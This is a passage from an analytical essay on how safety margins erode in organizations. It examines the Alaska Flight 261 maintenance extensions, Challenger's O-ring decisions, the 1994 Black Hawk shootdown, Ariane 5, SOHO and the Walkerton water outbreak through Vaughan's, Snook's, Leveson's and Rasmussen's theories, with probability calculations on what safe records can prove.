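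In the survey, DC-9 operators greased every 1,329 hours on average and MD-80 operators every 804, yet the DC-9s showed slightly less wear. These averages were reassuring, but they revealed little about the occasional nut that gets no fresh grease. In September 1991 the manufacturer sent a letter repeating its advice to grease every 600 hours, and the NTSB confirmed that Alaska Airlines' maintenance department had received it. The airline was then greasing every 1,200 hours, and three years later it extended the interval to 1,600.

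### Whether anyone assessed the steps together

The two intervals need to be assessed together because how long a nut can safely go without inspection depends on how fast it is wearing, which depends on the grease.

The NTSB's figures are enough for a rough calculation. Take a nut that has just passed inspection at the limit of 0.040 inch. Its threads begin to slide over those of the screw at about 0.093 inch. At the expected rate of wear, 9,550 hours would add less than 0.010 inch, so even the airline's long interval leaves plenty of margin. At 0.0057 inch per 1,000 hours, the rate of the nut reported in 1990, the same interval adds about 0.054 inch. That brings the total to 0.094, just past the point of failure. With an inspection every 7,200 hours, as the manufacturer recommended, the nut would have reached only 0.081 inch by the next check. (The calculation treats wear as steady, which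 it may not be.)

So the longer inspection interval could be fatal, but only if the nut lacked enough grease. The longer greasing interval made it more likely that a single missed or careless greasing would cause serious wear. The airline made its last two extensions three months apart. The NTSB found that the extensions magnified each other's effect, and its letter describes no analysis that considered them together.

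More than two-thirds of the increase came from flying each airplane more, not from a maintenance decision. The manufacturer recommended an end play check every 30 months or 7,200 flight hours, whichever came first. Alaska Airlines was the only US airline to use the 30 months without the limit on hours. In 1988, 26 months of flying had come to about 6,400 hours. At that rate, 30 months would have been about 7,400 hours. The other 2,150 hours or so of the increase came from the busier schedule. The people who planned that schedule were lengthening the inspection interval in flight hours, probably without knowing it.

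The rules for approving changes also made the total increase hard to see. Under the airline's program from 1995, its staff could lengthen the interval between periodic checks by up to 10% without FAA approval. Seven successive 10% increases would turn 5,000 hours into more than 9,700. The airline did not do this, and it asked the FAA to approve the 1996 extension. But under such a rule, reviewers compare each proposal with the current interval, when the important comparison is with the designers' original one.

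### The last inspection

On September 27, 1997, mechanics at Oakland measured the accident airplane's end play at 0.040 inch, exactly the limit. One mechanic had never seen so much wear, even on airplanes three times as old. He wrote up the reading, perhaps to get a second opinion, and an inspector and the shift's lead mechanic entered a plan to replace the nut. The airline had no spare in stock, and the next shifts found that the engineering order cited in the entry was for another model of airplane.

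On September 30 a lead mechanic on a different shift crossed out the planned replacement. He reasoned that a reading of 0.040 inch was within limits, so his colleagues should never have written it up. He ordered a new measurement, and his team got 0.033 inch five times in a row. The airplane left at three in the morning on October 2.

The lead mechanic was applying the written limit correctly, but the inspector also had a case. The inspector later recalled wondering how much further the nut could wear before it was out of limits, with the next check two years away. Douglas had chosen 0.040 inch in the 1960s as an amount of play that would not cause flutter or structural problems, when it recommended a check every 3,600 hours. By 1997 the airline was waiting about 9,550 hours between checks and nobody had tightened the limit to match, which is another case of asynchronous evolution.

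The measurements are also in doubt. The airline owned only one tool for loading the stabilizer during the check. The NTSB said the airline had made this tool itself, which the airline disputed. Similar tools that the airline built later did not meet Boeing's drawings, and some gave readings as much as 0.005 inch too low. If the Oakland tool had the same fault, the true value could have been over the limit when the first reading was 0.040 inch.

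The airplane crashed two months before its next check, which was due in March 2000. It had flown nearly 9,000 hours since the last one. To reach 0.093 inch in that time, the nut must have worn at six or seven times the expected rate, much like the worn nuts that operators had reported since the 1960s.

### The people who were supposed to catch it

The airline also changed the grease, because it wanted to use a single type across its mixed fleet. In September 1997 the manufacturer replied that it had no technical objection, although it had not finished its own tests and never did. It warned that the new grease washed off a little more easily in water, so some parts might need greasing more often. Two managers later testified that the change had required approval from the airline's reliability board, and neither could explain how the change had gone ahead without that approval.

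The airline notified the FAA of the change in its monthly report. The FAA's principal inspector explained how the agency handled such notices: "If you don't tell them, then it's accepted." He did not know whether anybody had looked at this one. The NTSB did not include the new grease in its probable cause. But the episode fits Dekker's claim about protective bodies, since three organizations had a chance to question the change and all let it through.

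The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) reported the NTSB's finding that the FAA's surveillance of the airline had been deficient for at least several years. The board's acting chairwoman, Carol Carmody, said that the FAA had "failed miserably". Dekker would not deny the failings, but he thinks such verdicts leave out why nobody saw them as failings at the time. He also holds that no organization, including a regulator, is immune to scarcity. The accident report does list a memorandum on staff shortages in the FAA office that supervised the airline.

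Dekker goes too far, though, when he writes of the end play extensions that "No rules were violated, no laws broken." The FAA had approved the intervals, but that approval does not cover the rest of the maintenance, including the missing signatures for the grease and the poor greasing that the NTSB named as the cause of the wear. Boeing estimated that the greasing took about four and a half hours of work, while the mechanic who last did it on this airplane estimated about an hour. According to the FAA's account of the accident, *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, the passage that carries grease to the threads was plugged with dry residue.

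The mechanic's working conditions support Dekker's point about normal work. At San Francisco, mechanics usually did this job in the evening, outdoors, from the basket of a lift truck and sometimes in the rain. They reached the screw through two small openings, and a hand in an opening blocked the view. One person did the job and signed for it, and nobody else had to inspect the work. All of this was routine, so no one would have thought to report it as an incident.

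Cost pressure, which is central to Dekker's theory, is harder to document here because the maintenance chronology contains dates and intervals but no motives. His reading is plausible, since an airline saves money when its airplanes spend less time in the hangar, but he knew the outcome when he wrote it, and hindsight may have influenced him.

In August 2000, the airline grounded 18 other MD-80s because it no longer trusted its homemade measuring tools. When mechanics measured the planes again with Boeing's tools, all 18 were within limits. Mechanics had been greasing more often since April, which may have helped a little. Still, most of the fleet had flown for years on the extended intervals without wearing out a nut. This suggests that the extensions were dangerous mainly because they left so little margin for a missed or poor greasing.

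## Taking an absence of accidents as proof of safety

Before Flight 261 crashed, Alaska Airlines and the FAA apparently took a lack of reported trouble with the screw and nut as a reason to inspect them less often. NASA reasoned similarly about the seals in the Space Shuttle's boosters, even though its records showed damaged seals as well as safe landings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced that reasoning in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She named the process *normalization of deviance*, in which people come to accept a departure from a safety norm as normal after it has repeatedly caused no disaster.

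### How O-ring damage became acceptable

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, often called the Rogers Commission, traced the loss to a joint in the right-hand solid rocket booster. Each booster was made of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, sealed each joint between segments to keep the hot gas in. A layer of putty shielded the O-rings from the heat.

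A 1977 NASA rule required almost every subsystem to be *fail-safe*, meaning that the crew could still end the mission successfully if it failed. The secondary O-ring met this requirement by backing up the primary. According to the Commission, neither NASA nor Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

A test cast doubt on the backup ring before the Shuttle first flew. In 1977 Thiokol filled a booster case with water under high pressure and found that the joint bent open, which could pull the metal away from the ring. Thiokol's analysis had predicted that the joint would close. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol's engineers did not think the test proved a serious problem, and NASA went ahead with larger rings and thicker shims instead of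 a new joint.

On the second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inch. Nobody raised this at the readiness review for the next flight. In December 1982, after further tests, Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened. It reclassified the joint from a part with a backup to one whose failure could by itself destroy the vehicle. The joint no longer met the fail-safe rule, so NASA headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers later testified that they had still expected the secondary ring to work unless the parts fit together unusually badly, an exception the waiver did not mention.

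After the tenth flight, in February 1984, inspectors found erosion in two joints. Thiokol calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inch, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inch missing had sealed. NASA approved the next flight on that margin of about 5%, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". Reviewers could now compare damage with a number, and they no longer saw damage below it as a fault.

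One precaution, a leak check, made the damage more common. Technicians pumped air between the rings to test whether they sealed. Putty could hide a leak at low pressure, so NASA raised the pressure in stages. But the air also blew holes in the putty, and in flight these holes directed jets of hot gas at the rings. In the joints that held the nozzles, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% at the original 50 pounds per square inch to 56% at 100 and 88% at 200. Engineers and managers knew about this side effect and accepted it because they wanted to be certain that the rings had seated.

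In January 1985 the Shuttle launched with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest so far. Hot gas got past primary rings and left soot in the grease behind them. Thiokol concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". On a flight that April, a primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed. Erosion removed 0.171 inch of the ring, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and the gas began to erode the secondary ring.

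Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, then imposed a *launch constraint*, which barred flights until engineers had resolved the problem or justified flying with it. He waived it for six flights in a row. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although a team was still working on a repair. Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request, but the people who ran the system recorded the problem as closed five days before *Challenger*'s launch. Vaughan told Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that NASA had "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

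### The burden of proof on the eve of launch

The forecast for launch time on January 28 was 26°F. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers advised Marshall by telephone conference not to launch with O-rings colder than 53°F. Cold rubber is stiffer, so they feared the rings would move too slowly to close the gap. The Commission heard that George Hardy of Marshall called himself "appalled" by the recommendation, though he said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Someone pointed out that gas had leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F too. Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers who argued hardest for a delay, could not quantify the danger.

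Thiokol's staff left the line for about half an hour. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation. Lund later explained that in earlier reviews Thiokol had always had to show that its motor was ready to fly, but that night its staff were trying to show that it would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said.

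Probably no one could have proved that the launch was unsafe. The engineers had no flight data below 53°F, and the boosters had survived every flight for which they did have data. Missing data would normally have been a reason to wait, but it became a reason to launch once the burden of proof had switched.

### Why Vaughan rejects the story of reckless managers

An obvious explanation is that managers knowingly risked the astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission concluded that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies Vaughan's theory to AI companies and contrasts it with an "amoral calculator" model, in which people consciously weigh what they would gain by violating a safety norm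 against what they could lose.

Vaughan thinks the people involved sincerely believed it was safe to fly. In *System Effects*, a later chapter comparing *Challenger* with the 2003 loss of *Columbia*, she explains how the evidence looked to them at the time. Shuttles returned from every mission with anomalies on many parts, so a scorched O-ring did not stand out. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. They discounted some of the worst damage because its circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. Thiokol, for example, blamed the January 1985 damage partly on the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Eventually damage became so common that it seemed to confirm their predictions.

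Schedule pressure still matters in Vaughan's account. NASA needed to keep launching, partly to secure its annual funding from Congress, and this shaped what she calls a *culture of production*. But NASA always stopped flying to repair a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, which managers who simply put the schedule first would presumably not have done. When the danger was ambiguous, NASA kept to the schedule because the program lacked the time and money to study every such problem thoroughly.

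Vaughan uses the term *structural secrecy* for the way an organization's structure can hide how serious a problem is, even if nobody is trying to conceal it. NASA's senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for their information, which became shorter as it moved up through the levels of review. After the cold flight in January 1985, an 18-page analysis listed low temperature as a concern. The Commission found that this analysis had become a one-page chart by the top-level review, and the chart did not mention temperature. NASA's safety staff could not run independent tests to challenge the project's conclusions.

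Some of Vaughan's claims are too broad. She writes that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem, but NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told the Commission that he would have insisted on a design change in 1982 if he had known there was no dependable backup. According to Psych Safety, a website that summarizes her book, she also found that no rules were broken. But NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, which apparently never learned of the one on the O-rings.

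That lapse does not show that anyone knowingly risked lives to save time. Even Boisjoly, who had warned in July 1985 that a joint failure could kill people, testified that he had been comfortable with flying under conditions like those of earlier flights.

NASA's later history also supports Vaughan. The managers it held responsible were transferred or retired early. Their successors came to accept foam breaking off during launch, and in 2003 a piece of it fatally damaged *Columbia*. If a few reckless people had been the main problem, removing them should have done more good.

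### What 24 safe flights could establish

*Challenger*'s last launch was the Shuttle program's 25th, and the first 24 had all returned safely. Suppose that every flight has the same chance *p* of ending in the loss of the vehicle, and that the flights are independent. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)^24. This falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 11.7%.

NASA's record of 24 safe flights is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a loss rate of up to 11.7% per flight, or slightly more than one in nine. At any higher rate, the chance of 24 safe flights would have been less than 5%. The true rate may have been much lower than 11.7%, but the count of safe flights could not rule that figure out.

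The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, asked people at NASA and its contractors to estimate the chance of losing a Shuttle on any given flight. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported answers ranging from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At management's figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

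| Loss rate per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights | Safe flights needed to rule out a higher rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 11.7% | 5% | 24 |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 79% | 299 |
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 99.98% | about 300,000 |

The two estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, but 24 safe flights were likely under either. They were only about 1.27 times as probable under the managers' estimate as under the engineers', so someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should have become only 56% confident in the managers' estimate after those flights. The loss of the 25th flight was 1,000 times as probable under the engineers' estimate as under the managers', which made it far stronger evidence than the 24 safe flights combined.

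Feynman also cited the record of other solid rockets, which had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. He thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. But the Shuttle used two boosters, which doubled the risk of a booster failure on each flight.

Feynman objected to officials treating O-ring damage as evidence of a safety margin. Because erosion had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test, they claimed a "safety factor of three". He compared this to a new bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its ordinary load. The design has failed even though the bridge is still standing, because the beam should not have cracked at all.

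He found this kind of reasoning about the main engines as well as the boosters. Under the original rule, NASA could certify an engine part for a given running time only if two samples had each run twice as long without failing. When cracks appeared in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the operating limit at 1,375 seconds. Officials then argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

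### Success as a reason to cut back

Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, argue that people increase the danger from one flight to the next, as well as misreading their record. Repeated success makes decision makers expect more success, and they get used to conditions that once worried them. Engineers and managers keep making fine adjustments as they learn from experience and pursue partly conflicting goals. These adjustments gradually make success less likely, and they continue until something serious goes wrong.

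An invented example shows how good such an organization's record can look. Suppose that the chance of losing a vehicle starts at 1 in 1,000, and that after each safe flight the organization trims its precautions enough to raise that chance by 10%. By the 25th flight, the risk is almost ten times what it was at the start. Yet the organization has a better than 90% chance of completing all 25 flights without a loss, and that record would seem to justify its managers' confidence. By the 45th flight, it is more likely than not to have lost a vehicle.

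Organizations probably do not always keep trimming precautions until a serious failure. Alaska Airlines, for example, shortened its greasing interval in 1987. People may also restore precautions after a near miss if they read it as a warning rather than as further proof that the system can cope.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to judge the manager of a fictional space mission, who made the same decisions in every version of the story. Participants rated the manager about as highly when luck had averted a failure as when the mission had simply succeeded. In a second experiment, people steering an imaginary Mars rover took more risk if they knew about earlier near misses. Because the missions were fictional, these results are better evidence of how people interpret a lucky escape than of what a launch team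 would do.

For *System Dynamics Approach to Model Risk in Complex Healthcare Settings*, Dierks, Dulac and colleagues observed and interviewed staff in outpatient surgery, where surgeons often went without an anaesthesiologist because waiting for one delayed the operation. From data on the most complex cases, they estimated that a patient exposed to a hazard had a 20% chance of harm without an anaesthesiologist and a 2% chance with one. At those rates, a surgeon who skips the specialist and meets such a hazard three times still has a 51% chance of seeing no harm. Another surgeon may follow the protocol and still see a patient harmed, which makes the specialist seem less useful. In the researchers' simulation, both experiences make skipping more likely next time, while harm after skipping resets the surgeon's tolerance for risk to zero. The researchers based these responses on what clinicians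 told them, so the simulation, like Morrison and Wears's, is not independent evidence that surgeons respond this way.

### How much a good record should count

A long record of safe operation does provide evidence of safety. If the Shuttle's risk of loss had been one in five per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights would have been about 0.5%, so the record made a risk that high very hard to believe.

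How much 24 safe flights should lower a more moderate estimate of risk depends on what people knew beforehand. Suppose an analyst starts from Feynman's hopeful figure of 1 failure in 100 for each booster, or about 1 in 50 for two, and gives it the same weight as a record of one loss in 50 flights. Adding 24 safe flights makes it one loss in 74, or about 1.4%. That is a useful reduction of about a third, but the same method would need almost 100,000 safe flights to reach the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000.

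The calculation also assumes that the flights were alike. NASA began using the higher test pressure on all the joints between segments in February 1984, so only 15 of the 24 safe flights had joints tested that way. Those 15 flights alone are compatible with a loss rate of up to 18%.

Temperature differed even more. The Commission put the joint temperature at *Challenger*'s launch at 31°F, 22 degrees below the previous minimum. Only four earlier launches had joint temperatures of 63°F or below. Even if all of them count as comparable, four safe flights are compatible with a loss rate of up to 53%.

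Engineers who understand how a system works can sometimes apply its safety record to new conditions. In this case the physical evidence suggested that cold increased the danger. In tests that Thiokol reported in June 1985, an O-ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

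The flight record contained a warning too, but people had to include the uneventful flights to see it. On the night before the launch, managers compared only the flights with O-ring damage. These ranged from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The Commission later added the flights without damage. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged seals in the joints between segments, compared with only three of the 20 warmer launches. (NASA never recovered the boosters from one of those 20.)

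The higher test pressure probably doesn't fully explain this. All four cold launches came after NASA had introduced it, but among the 15 flights with that pressure, the Commission's table shows damage in these joints on all four cold launches and on only two of the 11 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold launches would be among the six with damage would have been about 1%.

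## Work practice and safety controls that change at different speeds

NASA's engineers examined the damaged O-rings after each flight and decided that the damage was acceptable. In many organizations nobody makes such a decision. People change how they work while the written procedures stay the same, or managers reorganize one part of a system without changing the controls on it or the parts that depended on it. Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behaviour, studied the first pattern. Nancy Leveson studied the second, borrowing an idea from the French psychologist Jacques Leplat.

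### Snook's practical drift

Snook set out his theory of *practical drift* in *Friendly Fire* (2000), a book about American fighter pilots who shot down two American helicopters over Iraq. Its publisher, Princeton University Press, gives his definition as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". ISHN's *practical drift and writing safety rules* quotes the definition with "local practice" instead of "practice". The word "local" matters because each unit drifts in its own direction.

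Snook's stages depend partly on whether people follow the organization's common rules or act according to the task in front of them. They also depend on how closely units rely on each other. Units are *tightly coupled* when one unit's actions immediately affect another, and *loosely coupled* when each can change its habits without the others noticing.

| Stage | What governs behaviour | Coupling | What happens |
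|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | Common rules | Tight | Planners write rules for the worst case, when every unit depends on the others |
| Engineered | Common rules | Loose | Units start work under those rules but seldom need each other |
| Applied | Local tasks | Loose | Each unit keeps the parts of the rules that help with its own work |
| Failed | Local tasks | Tight | An event forces the units to act together, and their habits no longer fit |

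The planners' rules take effort every day but matter most on the rare days when units meet. On other days, a crew that skips a radio call or an extra check loses nothing and saves some time. New members learn the shorter routine from their colleagues and may never find out it differs from the written one.

Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* describes the rules as global and static and the tasks as local and dynamic, and says operators come to realize that following every rule would make the job impossible. That is sometimes true, but a rule can also lapse for a simpler reason, such as nobody in the unit ever seeing its purpose.

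*Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014) defines practical drift as unintentional. This fits the overall result better than each step, since a crew may deliberately skip the radio call without anyone deciding that two units should become unable to work together.

A long period without incidents is poor evidence that units can still work together safely. If an event requiring close cooperation has a 1 in 500 chance of happening on any working day, the chance of a 250-day working year without one is 0.998^250, or about 61%. In that year, the units may have completed thousands of safe tasks without testing whether their habits are compatible.

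### How two flights met over northern Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies kept Iraqi aircraft out of northern Iraq to protect the Kurds there. Air Force F-15 fighters patrolled the no-fly zone, and Army Black Hawk helicopters carried officials to and from Kurdish villages. Controllers aboard an AWACS, a large radar plane, were responsible for both. On April 14, 1994, two F-15 pilots mistook two Black Hawks for Iraqi Mi-24 "Hind" helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board, according to New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*.

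The operation had run for about three years without such an accident. The fighters flew high and fast, while the helicopters stayed low in the valleys, so the crews seldom had to deal with each other. The crews' habits had moved away from the common rules in several ways.

Aircraft were supposed to transmit one electronic identification code outside the zone and another inside it. The helicopter crews had long used the outside code in both places, and apparently no one had corrected them. They also stayed on the en route radio channel inside the zone, where the fighters used a different one. The AWACS controllers had got used to this. According to the fighter pilots' orders, no other aircraft would enter the zone before the fighters had searched it, but helicopters routinely did.

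None of these habits had caused an accident while the two groups worked apart. On April 14, the fighter pilots found two unknown helicopters in airspace they expected to be empty. They checked for the inside code and got no answer. Under the written rules, a friendly aircraft would have answered, so the silence was evidence that the helicopters were not friendly, but only if their crews followed the same rules.

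Snook's central point is that each unit had adapted to its own work but still expected the others to follow the rules. A fighter pilot who knew every detail of the regulations would have been more confident in the wrong conclusion than one who knew what helicopter crews actually did.

The AWACS crew might have corrected the mistake. US Deadly Events' *1994 — April 14, Two USAF F-15s Shoot down 2 USA Black Hawks* quotes a New York Times report that some controllers on the plane knew the helicopters were American and failed to warn the fighter pilots. According to Leveson, the surveillance officer thought she was responsible for identifying aircraft only south of the 36th parallel, while the controller for the area to the north thought she was covering his area too.

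The day after the shootdown, the Los Angeles Times' *Elaborate Safety Measures Failed to Avert Disaster* reported a general's comment that the AWACS, F-15 and Black Hawk crews should have been "tied in tightly" by a meeting scheduled for the previous Wednesday. A meeting can do this only if the crews discuss what they actually do. If each crew had only confirmed that it would follow the orders, the meeting could have strengthened the false expectation.

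*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, attributes the accident to inadequate control at each level of the organization. An Army base controlled the helicopter flights, and an Air Force base controlled everything else in the airspace. Their nearest common commander was far above both. Leveson notes in her later book that the investigation identified 130 factors. The military tried only one person, the senior director of the AWACS crew, and the court acquitted him.

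### Asynchronous evolution

Some of those 130 factors had little to do with crews taking shortcuts. The mission in northern Iraq had changed, and a person important to communication between the Army and the Air Force had left, but nobody adjusted the rest of the arrangement to make up for either change. Leveson treats both as examples of *asynchronous evolution*.

Leplat used the term in 1987 for accidents in which one part of a system changes without the necessary changes in related parts. Leveson applies it to the safety control structure and includes cases where part of a well-designed system deteriorates. People who depend on that part still expect it to work as before. In the shootdown, for instance, the F-15s had jam-resistant radios whose transmissions the Black Hawks could not receive. The fighter pilots had a list of aircraft types that required switching to an ordinary radio mode,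 but the Black Hawk was not on it.

Leplat studied accidents in the steel industry. In one plant, workers in the transport department relied on a signal that showed the state of the blast furnace. The signal broke and stayed broken because the furnace department and the transport department were each waiting for the other to repair it. A study that Leplat cites found that 67% of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas where two groups worked together, although these areas made up only a small part of the total.

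The size of the difference depends on what "small" means. If shared areas made up 10% of all activity, the incident rate per unit of activity would be about 18 times as high there as elsewhere ((67/10) / (33/90)). Shared work may also be more dangerous in itself, so the figure does not show how much of the difference came from poor coordination. But it is consistent with the pattern over Iraq, where the helicopters normally flew in the boundary areas of the no-fly zone and the procedures for handling aircraft there were vague.

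*Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) uses the term more broadly, for a whole series of decisions that moves a system into a high-risk state. In that sense, it is almost a synonym for drift. The narrower definition is more useful because an analyst can apply it to a particular change, list everything that depended on the old arrangement, and check whether each item was adjusted.

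### An outdated rule and an outdated picture

Leveson analyses safety in terms of control, as an engineer would analyse a thermostat. A controller, which may be a device, a person or a government agency, needs a goal, a way to act, feedback about the process it controls and a model of that process. Its *control algorithm* is the procedure it uses to decide what to do, and its *process model* is its picture of the process's current state and how that state can change.

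Asynchronous evolution appears in two places in her classification of control flaws. In one, the process changes but nobody updates the control algorithm to match. In the other, the process changes and the controller's model does not keep up. For example, a hospital manager may know that the number of scans has doubled but still audit only 20 a month. Another may have a rule that increases audits with the workload but not know that the workload has increased. Telling both managers about the increase would solve only the second one's problem.

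The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996 is an example of an outdated algorithm. The rocket's inertial reference system, which measures its position and movement, used software from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 followed a different trajectory and built up horizontal speed about five times as quickly. Less than 40 seconds into the flight, the software tried to store a value related to that speed in a 16-bit format that was too small to hold it.

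Such a format can hold whole numbers up to 32,767. Suppose the value had reached 10,000 (an invented figure) at the same point in an Ariane 4 flight. The limit would then have been more than three times the value. Multiplying the value by five gives 50,000, which exceeds the limit, so the margin is gone even though the software is identical.

The backup inertial unit ran the same software and shut down for the same reason, so the redundancy that protects against a random fault did not help here. The main unit then sent an error message, which the attitude control software interpreted as flight data. Leveson classifies that step as incorrect processing of feedback. Within a fraction of a second, an outdated algorithm had produced a wrong process model, in this case a wrong estimate of which way the rocket was pointing, and the computer issued an unsafe command to the engine nozzles.

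Ariane 5 was a new rocket lost on its first flight, so its operators had no years in which to drift. Its loss still illustrates the mismatch, because the software stayed the same while the trajectory changed, and we don't need an effort gradient or a lax crew to explain why that was unsafe. The use of adult pacemakers in children involved the same kind of mismatch.

The operators of SOHO, a spacecraft that observes the Sun, had an outdated model of how it worked. Engineers had changed a procedure for spinning down its gyroscopes, but the operators did not know that it now worked differently. During an emergency in June 1998, the operators compared the readings of two gyroscopes without realizing that one of them was not spinning. They concluded that the working gyroscope was faulty and switched it off. The spacecraft lost its orientation and contact with the ground, and engineers needed months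 to recover it.

According to Leveson, contact was lost partly because nobody told the operators that the procedure had changed. Comparing two instruments was a reasonable way to look for a fault and would have worked if both had been running. Ariane's software, by contrast, could not have used information about the new trajectory, because the engineers had given it no other way to handle the larger number.

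### Walkerton's water

In May 2000, contaminated drinking water killed seven people and made more than 2,300 ill in Walkerton, a town of about 5,000 in Ontario, Canada. Heavy rain had washed bacteria from cattle manure, including a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, into a shallow municipal well. The farmer had followed proper practices. The well had stood near farmland since 1978. Its basic weakness had changed little by 2000, but the institutions that were supposed to keep contaminated water from the public had changed.

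Leveson describes Ontario's water system through two safety constraints. Water quality must not be compromised, and if it is, public health measures must reduce people's exposure, for example by warning them. Local operators had to add enough chlorine to kill bacteria and then measure the *residual*, the chlorine left over after reacting with whatever was in the water. A low residual gives a quick hint of contamination. Laboratory analysis of water samples is more accurate but slower.

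A public inquiry under Justice Dennis O'Connor later traced how both constraints had weakened. In 1994 the province revised its guidelines to call for continuous chlorine and turbidity monitors at wells that surface water could reach. But the environment ministry had no program for checking which existing wells the new guidelines covered, and Walkerton's well remained without the monitors.

In 1996, as part of budget cuts, the province stopped testing water for municipalities, which then had to use private laboratories. When the government ran the testing, its own officials could learn of a bad result and pass it on. The province did not legally require private laboratories to notify the ministry and the local medical officer of health of bad results. In 1997 the health minister asked for a change in the law or an assurance that laboratories would notify the authorities. The environment minister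 declined to propose legislation, saying the existing guidelines already covered the matter.

For a while the missing rule made little difference in Walkerton, because the town's private laboratory reported bad results to the ministry anyway. In the spring of 2000 the utility switched to another laboratory, which reported results only to its client. This ordinary change of supplier removed the last regular route by which a bad result could reach the authorities without going through the utility's staff.

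Those staff had also drifted, for years using too little chlorine, skipping daily measurements and entering false figures in their records. An inspection in 1998 found serious problems, but the ministry did not follow up. Rasmussen observed that no control system performs better than its measuring channel, and much of the data available to the ministry at Walkerton was invented.

Contamination entered the system on or shortly after May 12. The operators took samples on May 15, and the new laboratory reported *E. coli* to the utility's general manager on May 17. He concealed the result when health officials began asking about illness in the town on May 19. The officials did not tell residents to boil their water until May 21, nine days after the contamination probably began.

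The inquiry found that with direct notification, the warning would have come by May 19 at the latest and spared hundreds of people from illness. A faster laboratory report could not have undone earlier exposure, but the inquiry found that continuous monitors would have prevented the outbreak. Both the change in laboratory testing, which made the outbreak worse, and the lack of monitors, which allowed it to happen, are cases of asynchronous evolution.

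Walkerton fits Snook's theory less neatly than the shootdown does. The well's operators departed from written procedure for many years without visible harm, until a rainstorm made chlorination essential. But the inquiry found that they knew their practices were unacceptable. They also falsified readings, which people merely following an established local routine have no need to do. They kept drinking the water themselves, though, so they probably did not believe they were endangering anyone.

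Leveson and her colleagues modelled the Walkerton accident with her method, and Vicente and Christoffersen modelled it with Rasmussen and Svedung's framework, on which her method builds. Both groups could fit their approach to the accident, which shows that analysts can use either to organize a complicated history, though neither group predicted the accident.

### Why the upper levels respond late

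The delays at Walkerton ranged from days for a laboratory result to years for a change in inspections. Rasmussen expected such differences. In his account, technology changes much faster than management structures, and legislation changes even more slowly. He cites Michael Baram's finding that regulators in the United States typically needed 6 to 10 years to develop adequate *prescriptive rules*, which tell a company exactly what to do, such as which guard to fit on a machine.

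In control theory, different kinds of delay call for different responses. Leveson separates the time before an instruction takes effect, the time the process takes to respond, and the time before the controller learns what happened. A ministry that issues a new guideline may wait months for a town to buy the equipment and years for an inspector to confirm that it works. Meanwhile, officials can easily treat the guideline as if it were already protecting people.

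One remedy is to let people closer to the work make the detailed decisions. Rasmussen describes a US requirement, the *general duty clause*, under which employers must provide workplaces free from recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. The regulator states the required result and the company works out how to achieve it, so the regulator does not have to write a new rule for each new machine.

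Critics worried that requirements of this kind were too loose and hard to enforce. Governments responded by making companies document how they complied and disclose the documents to the agency and to people at risk. This reduces delay because the company can act quickly, but the regulator now relies on the company's account of its own work, and the company is under pressure to save money. Walkerton's falsified records show how that reliance can go wrong, even though the ministry had written down what it expected.

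### When a review comes too late

The imaginary workplace from the discussion of Rasmussen's model gives a speed of drift to compare with these delays. It loses 0.5 units of its 10-unit margin a month, so, ignoring random variation, it has none left after 20 months.

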